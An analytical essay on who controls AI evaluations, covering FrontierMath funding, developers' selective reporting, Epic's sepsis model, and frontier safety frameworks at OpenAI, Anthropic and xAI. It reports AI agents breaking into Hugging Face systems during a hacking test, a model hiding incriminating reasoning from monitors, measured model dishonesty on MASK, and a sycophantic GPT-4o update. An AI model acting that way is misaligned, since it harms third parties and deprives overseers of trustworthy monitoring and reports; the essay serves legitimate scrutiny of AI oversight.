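Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, from unpublished problems so that models could not memorise the answers. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch holds back for independent testing. Epoch remains free to test any model and publish the results.

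Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had not been told about OpenAI's role, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email, and most seem to have assumed that only Epoch would see the questions. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians (The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

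None of this shows that OpenAI misused its access. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test even without training on it. It could try several versions of a model, see which solves the most problems and release that one, much as developers did on Arena. Outsiders can't check a verbal promise, but Epoch's held-back set is a good defence because a model chosen this way should do noticeably worse on questions its developer has never seen.

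Expensive tests need funding, and AI companies have more money and more interest in hard mathematics problems than most other funders. Companies that fund a test should at least disclose it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) now states beside its chart that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The scores come from "private" problem sets, which the public cannot see but OpenAI may be able to.

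Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the money, computers and model access it depends on. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, teams that controlled only the design were at most partly independent. The mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath questions had even less control, because they had no say in who would see the questions.

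### What developers leave out

Developers can also avoid an unwelcome result by not reporting on a subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A report scored 0 for a subject it did not mention, 1 for a vague remark, 2 for concrete results and 3 for enough detail to understand how the developer had obtained them.

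Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' reports scored 2.64. The method probably exaggerates this gap. The researchers searched for outside papers on each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, but they counted developers' launch reports even when these didn't address the subject. Also, the scores measure how detailed the reporting is, so a badly designed test could score a 3 if its developer described it fully.

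Developers' reporting generally became less detailed over time:

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | Average of all seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| July–September 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

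Reuel and colleagues found the same decline within individual companies, so new companies that never reported much could explain only part of the fall. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models and only vague remarks for the most recent one in the study. The average recovered in the last quarter, but reporting on environmental impact did not.

Ten interviews with developers help explain selective reporting. One interviewee said that companies saw the environment as a touchy subject and, to avoid looking bad, reported nothing about it. Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Developers also had more innocent reasons, including a shortage of staff and of good tests for privacy and working conditions. These reasons are a weaker excuse for not reporting environmental impacts,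 because developers had been reporting them a few years earlier.

Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions. But if the developer doesn't report how much electricity it used to train the model, or what it paid the people who labelled the data, no independent test can supply those figures.

### Epic's sepsis predictor

Hospitals were able to check Epic Systems' claims about its sepsis model because they had their own records of what happened to patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes medical records software, released the model in 2018 to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

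Researchers often measure a sepsis prediction tool by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. Epic's fact sheet gave figures of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

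Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers accepted that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis, and said the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The Michigan team also ignored warnings that came after staff had acted. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could include cases of sepsis that a doctor already suspected. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies of the model with AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

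Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed some of these criticisms and let hospitals adjust it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so the study largely confirmed the developer's figures this time.

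The choice of measure still affected the results. The AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86 when Wong and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, rather than judging the hospital visit as a whole. At a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

Even the 60% figure excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available, because these scores were unreliable. They therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. This is defensible, since no tool could have given those patients much warning. But they made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases at Michigan.

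The first independent check to draw wide attention came three years after hospitals began using the model, and hospitals kept using it afterwards. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

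## Who sets the safety thresholds at frontier AI companies

Hospitals could compare Epic's sepsis warnings with their own patient records. Outsiders have no such records for the gravest risks of powerful AI models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so they rely heavily on tests that developers design and judge themselves. Leading developers explain how they do this in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks from their most capable models. In these frameworks, developers typically set thresholds and promise safeguards for models that reach them.

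At OpenAI and Anthropic, central safety staff and executives, rather than product teams, run the safety framework. However, they still work for the company that profits from the launch.

### Who holds each duty

The table shows how three developers divide the seven duties of monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now also called SpaceXAI.

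| Duty | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the metric | Staff in an undisclosed team; the Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how harm could happen | Internal experts | The company |
| Set the threshold | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The company |
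| Collect the data | Undisclosed; outside testers in some cases | Internal experts; outside testers in some cases | The company; outside testers in some cases |
| Compute the result | Undisclosed | Internal experts | The company |
| Interpret the result | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, then the chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The company |
| Decide what to do | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer; in some cases the board and trust must also approve | The company |
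| Publish the results or change the rules | Publication: undisclosed. Changes: as for thresholds | Publication: undisclosed. Changes: as for thresholds, after the board consults the trust | The company |

xAI assigns the duty to "the company" without naming an officer, team or committee. It does appoint "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for incidents.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives product teams a formal role in setting thresholds. But OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as "cross-functional" and does not list its members, so outsiders cannot tell whether any members are also responsible for a product.

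### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

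Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have High or Critical capability. The framework does not disclose these scores.

Staff then send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as tests by human experts. It weighs all the evidence, so a test score alone does not determine the conclusion.

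If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can recommend releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

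OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and may be reappointed, so anyone who advises against an important launch depends on the leaders they obstructed to reappoint them. Utah's auditor warns town governments against this kind of arrangement, in which an officer supervises the person meant to check that officer's work. The board is formally a stronger check, but it learns about decisions largely from the leadership. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for executives to ignore the advice quietly.

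OpenAI also chose which harms would have thresholds. It counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. In the 15 April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not meet the criteria, and said it would handle the risk through other policies.

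Ten days later, the company finished releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The framework was unlikely to stop that update, since flattery harms people gradually and one at a time. There is a good case for reserving a special process for catastrophes, but doing so leaves more ordinary harms to the normal release process, where the company had relied partly on usage figures in deciding to release the update.

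In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the older framework, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers two more risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. Its upper tiers for biology and cyberattacks closely follow the older framework's High and Critical levels, but it describes no tiers for manipulation, and most of those for loss of control are still exploratory. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

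The new document is more specific about who can change it. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety, security, compliance and legal affairs, and senior executives can all propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. Major changes go to the board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight, and the company must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. Readers will therefore find out if OpenAI weakens a tier, though possibly only after the change takes effect.

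### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating, the company's highest threshold, for its forthcoming model Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI was also dealing with an incident in which its agents, while taking a hacking test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These delays are good evidence that a company will sometimes slow its own development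 under a threshold it set itself, although the break-in may have influenced OpenAI as much as the threshold did.

The framework had committed OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capabilities, rather than just slow it, until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The 2025 version listed requirements only for High models, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. On 18 August, the company still said it "will evolve" the framework, while some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls.

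OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI's 2025 framework gave outsiders no Critical standard to compare the company's new safeguards with, although OpenAI described many of those safeguards publicly and may well have settled on a standard internally. In a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the framework, staff should choose a threshold for how well each safeguard must work. OpenAI did not state the threshold for this test in its announcement, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% was a comfortable pass or a narrow one.

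OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which monitors read. However, none of OpenAI's four posts about Astra that summer mentioned the Safety Advisory Group, so readers cannot tell from them what the group advised or whether executives followed its advice.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

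If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

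A reasonable argument supports this clause. If a rival's model will explain how to attack a power grid, an attacker whom OpenAI refuses can use that model instead. Strict refusals at OpenAI would then obstruct engineers who protect power grids while stopping few attackers.

The clause could let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 60%. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might rule this out, but OpenAI would make that assessment itself, perhaps while losing customers to the rival. If several careful developers adopted the same clause, the least careful one could end up setting the minimum for all of them. The duty to announce the change is the most useful check because it gives outsiders a chance to object.

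### Who decides at Anthropic

The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It relies on risk reports, which the company produces every three to six months to make its case about how much risk its models pose and whether the benefits justify it. Internal experts assess the risks and draft each report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release.

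Anthropic sends the report, the internal criticism and the decision to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. The board and the trust normally receive the report only after it has been approved. Both must approve it themselves if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. OpenAI's rival-release clause has no such requirement, although OpenAI's board could still reverse a decision made under that clause.

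Anthropic's responsible scaling officer proposes changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations. An accountant would prefer to separate these duties. To limit this concentration, Anthropic lets staff report violations to an executive who does not work under the officer, requires that complaints about the officer's own conduct also go to a board member, and shares each full risk report with at least 200 employees. But the policy does not specify who appoints the officer or can dismiss them.

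Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deciding whether to approve them. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what has changed.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating or dramatically speeding up AI research. The company's own measurement therefore helps determine whether an outsider must check its work. The trust's power to ask for a review, which Anthropic added in April 2026, is valuable because it does not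 depend on that measurement.

Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there, and the trust must approve their selection. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. Anthropic hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board sees the report.

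### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The previous version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated the measures Anthropic plans to take on its own from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. It also introduced risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, which the company says are not hard commitments.

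Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. A pause could then leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

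The argument could be right, but it depends on how other companies and governments would respond to a pause. For instance, a pause could reduce the danger if it persuaded a government to regulate, even if some competitors kept going. The argument also supports what Anthropic's investors would want, so the company is poorly placed to judge it alone. The board and trust must approve decisions based on marginal risk, which addresses part of this problem.

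Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy retains some commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay development until it does. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation applies, and expects to often lack enough information to be sure.

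The policy had already been moving away from fixed rules. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on preset tests and instead required staff to argue that a model was well short of each threshold. It said fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Medical editors defended unplanned trial outcomes similarly. The explanation is plausible in both fields, but flexibility also gives an interested party more room to choose a measure that suits it.

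Anthropic's public changelog makes up for some of this lost rigidity by letting readers follow changes to the rules, much as they can follow a change of endpoint in a well-reported clinical trial. It records four further revisions between February and July 2026, not all of which loosened the rules. One strengthened the trust, for example, while another reduced the number of staff entitled to see a full risk report.

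### xAI's numerical limits

xAI took a different approach in August 2025. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) contained numerical limits that anyone could compare with a reported score. Its models had to have a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, and to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry.

MASK measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Testers put the model in a situation that rewards lying and record its answer. They then ask about the same fact in neutral conditions to find out what the model "believes", and compare the two answers. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reported these results on a modified version of the test:

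| | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|
| xAI's limit of August 2025 | below 50% |
| Grok 4 | 43% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 27% |
| Grok 4.20, several agents working together | not reported |

Grok 4 would have met xAI's 50% limit while lying on more than two-fifths of the test questions. xAI published the framework at the same time as its first model card, a report on a model's safety tests, so it could have known how its models scored when it chose the limit. A company can use a limit slightly above a model's present score to detect whether a later model is worse. But meeting that limit does not show that the present score is acceptable unless there is some reason to think that a 50% rate is safe. The limit soon became too loose to be much use even for detecting a decline, since a successor to Grok 4.20 could have lied 80% more often than that model and still passed.

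xAI counts a lie only if the model holds a consistent belief, but it divides the number of lies by all the questions, so a model can also appear more honest because it has fewer consistent beliefs. Suppose one model has consistent beliefs on 80 of 100 questions and lies about 40 of them, while another has consistent beliefs on 50 and lies about 25. Both lie half the time when they have a consistent belief, but the first has a dishonesty rate of 40% and the second 25%. Nothing suggests that having fewer consistent beliefs explains Grok 4.20's improvement, which xAI thinks may have come from following instructions better.

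xAI did not report a multi-agent score because the test's instructions interfere with those that the agents receive. This is a sensible technical reason, but it means that xAI released a version of Grok 4.20 that no one could compare with the limit.

The limit on restricted queries is harder to check because xAI gave no rate, reporting only that its filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. A filter that let through just under one in 20 requests would offer limited protection against someone persistent. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter may block every version of one question and miss another entirely. xAI could also ban a user who kept trying.

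*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, called the framework's limits "near-meaningless". It argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a powerful AI system pursues harmful aims of its own. The post also criticised xAI's treatment of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. xAI had written that the model's MASK results did not raise serious concerns because the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, but the framework's limit made no exception for coding models.

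That criticism shows the value of publishing even a poor number, because an outsider could compare xAI's conduct with its rule and point out the difference. By December the company had renamed its policy the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and in the June 2026 version the sections on loss of control and on accepting risk contain no numerical limit. In that version, xAI promises to review the "risk tiers" for each type of risk, in a sentence identical to one in OpenAI's governance framework from the previous month. OpenAI describes its tiers for three types of risk, but xAI's sections on risk do not describe any.

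### Safety staff and the company's interest

Suppose the cleaning company lets a safety team, rather than the product team, choose how much harmful advice its chatbot may give. Nobody on the safety team gets a bonus for the launch, so they have less reason to pick a lenient limit. But if the chatbot brings in most of the company's revenue, the safety staff could also lose their jobs if it is switched off. They may also own shares, and they work every day with the colleagues whose launch they would be stopping.

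Safety staff at a frontier developer are in a similar position, with far more money at stake. They may also believe that the world is better off if their employer stays ahead of less careful rivals, a belief on which Anthropic's policy partly rests. Anyone who holds this belief has a principled reason to approve a borderline case, even without a bonus at stake.

There is still a strong case for letting companies set thresholds. Their staff can test versions of a model without its usual refusals, and they know about new abilities months before the public does. They can also act quickly. OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical and announced it the next day. Companies also wrote thresholds when no one else had. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Developers have since borrowed from one another. OpenAI based its Capabilities Reports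 partly on Anthropic's and drew on a framework by Meta for its criteria for tracking risks. A regulator that fixed detailed tests in 2023 would probably have chosen some that are now useless.

These advantages mostly concern designing tests and responding to results. They are weaker reasons to let a company decide how much risk the public should bear or whether its own evidence is good enough. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably to have third parties govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

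## How Anthropic judged whether it had crossed its own threshold

For now, Anthropic decides for itself whether its models have crossed its thresholds. One threshold concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research, because much faster research could quickly bring on every other danger on the company's list. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was still too small to meet the threshold, and in November it told investors that it had met it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed the company's risk reports three times that year. It agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found serious faults in how Anthropic argued or presented its case.

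According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. It can also trigger an outside review and the company's promises about matching competitors' precautions, but it does not oblige Anthropic to stop work. These consequences are fairly mild, although publicly admitting that it had crossed the threshold could strengthen calls for regulation.

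### Three wordings of one threshold

Anthropic's earlier policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the new one had no threshold for entry-level work. The remaining threshold was about the pace of AI progress as a whole. The table compares that threshold's wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) with the versions of April and July.

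| | Version 3.0 (24 February) | Version 3.1 (2 April) | Version 3.4 (8 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | A model could fit two years of AI progress into one | Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress | Same as April |
| Compared with | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | The rate expected without significant help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate observed without such help |
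| Cause | Not specified separately | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Same as April |
| Future trend | Not specified | Could lead to even greater acceleration | Seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |
| Alternative test | None | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Same as April |

Anthropic called the April change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and the company said it meant the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example. If better methods and more computing power together normally improve AI ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' improvement in one year, or 81-fold.

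Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its research at Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of progress. Some progress comes from extra computing power, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total rate on their own. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times as fast once they have used up the easier ideas. Cotra considers these figures very uncertain. Still, if the threshold had been a doubling of researchers' productivity, Anthropic would probably have crossed it much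 earlier.

Anthropic chose the more natural reading, since the February wording was about AI progress. But the April version also changed the threshold. Adding the conditions about cause and future trend made it harder to meet, while letting Anthropic count progress it only expected made it easier.

Both July changes made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose a capability index would normally rise 10 points a year without help from AI, but once rose 13 points a year over three generations of models. The April version requires a rise of 20 points a year, and the July version requires 26. The stricter comparison makes statistical sense because a company that measures itself against an unusually slow period will seem to have sped up when it has only returned to normal.

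*responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge such revisions on their merits and not presume that a change is bad. That is reasonable, but outsiders also need to know how the company's latest figures would have been judged under each version. When the July wording took effect, one week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, Anthropic knew roughly how close it was to the threshold, but readers did not.

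### The staff survey

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low" and said Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate that research fully. The evidence included a survey of staff about how they used the model.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and badly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

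The small sample matters because a few teams may benefit from AI long before everyone else. If one employee in ten had seen a model do nearly all of a researcher's job, a random survey of 15 people would include none of them about a fifth of the time (0.9^15).

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. A single answer could not have changed the overall result much, and the mistake may have been clerical. But it favoured the company's conclusion, and noticing it required access to the underlying responses.

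METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then. Even if a survey correctly finds that no model can replace a researcher, it may provide little evidence about whether researchers work much faster with models.

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development unaided in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and other measures that would give earlier warning.

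### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. The company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts what METR found in a private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the numbers for one of the company's main early measures of progress.

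If an index used to rise by 10 points a year, a speed-up of 1.97 means it now rises by 19.7, while the threshold requires 20. No one can measure AI progress that precisely. Anthropic's public statement agreed with its central estimate, but a reader could not tell whether that estimate was 1.2, well below the threshold, or 1.97, so close that the true figure might be over it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

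METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". These conclusions are compatible because a company can set a threshold well below the point of real danger, though the warning works only if the company promptly announces that its models have crossed it.

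### Why the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9

METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up, using internal data up to October. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The calculation is a simple ratio:

speed-up = rise in the index per year since October 2025 ÷ rise per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The result depends heavily on choices that people can reasonably dispute:

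| Analysis | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other assumptions and methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| An earlier estimate, before Anthropic's newest unreleased models | About 1.7 |

Anyone who builds such an index has to decide how much harder one task is than another. The harder the hardest tasks are assumed to be, the more a model is judged to have improved when it starts solving them. According to Brinsa, changing this assumption moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The narrower confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

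The choice of period matters because Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025. If its index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one, the speed-up would be 1.9-fold. With a more typical earlier rate of 13 points, it would be only about 1.5-fold. The July version of the threshold guards against this problem by requiring a comparison with the fastest extended period.

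The choice of models can raise or lower the estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

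Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, he writes, one could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The newer internal models make that explanation much less plausible, but only the company can decide to share their scores.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They also relied on evidence besides the index, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not have settled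 the question.

METR's estimate is also narrower than the threshold, because it concerns well-specified tasks rather than AI capabilities in aggregate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

In early November Anthropic warned potential investors in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Cotra wrote the next day that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November the company amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

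The policy allows this, because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic "observes or expects". But the definition does not specify how far ahead the company should look. In August, Anthropic put its speed-up just below two, so it might well have expected to pass two soon. Under the same definition, it could have defended either declaring the threshold met then or waiting for firmer observations in November.

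The wording also leaves open what counts as the normal rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and hiring and other factors for the rest. Suppose progress is now exactly twice as fast as before. By METR's guess, it would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI has sped it up by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. Anthropic is then still below the threshold if "the rate expected without significant help from AI" includes the effect of hiring, but has reached it if the phrase means the old rate. The policy gives some support to the second reading, because it covers AI's contribution in a separate condition.

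Sam McCandlish, the responsible scaling officer who interprets the policy, also co-founded the company. After METR's assessment, he wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". That is a fair account of the evidence, but it means the conclusion depended largely on how people with a stake in the company chose to read an ambiguous rule. Like the business students in the road accident case, they could have favoured their own side without noticing.

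None of this shows that Anthropic tried to mislead anyone. It gave METR the private report, including the less convenient sentence, and research continued to speed up between August and November, so it had some new evidence when it changed its conclusion. Its commercial interests were also mixed. A company may prefer to avoid the duties and scrutiny that come with a dangerous capability, but if it is about to sell shares, it may also want investors to know how quickly it is improving.

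### Two other checks on the August report

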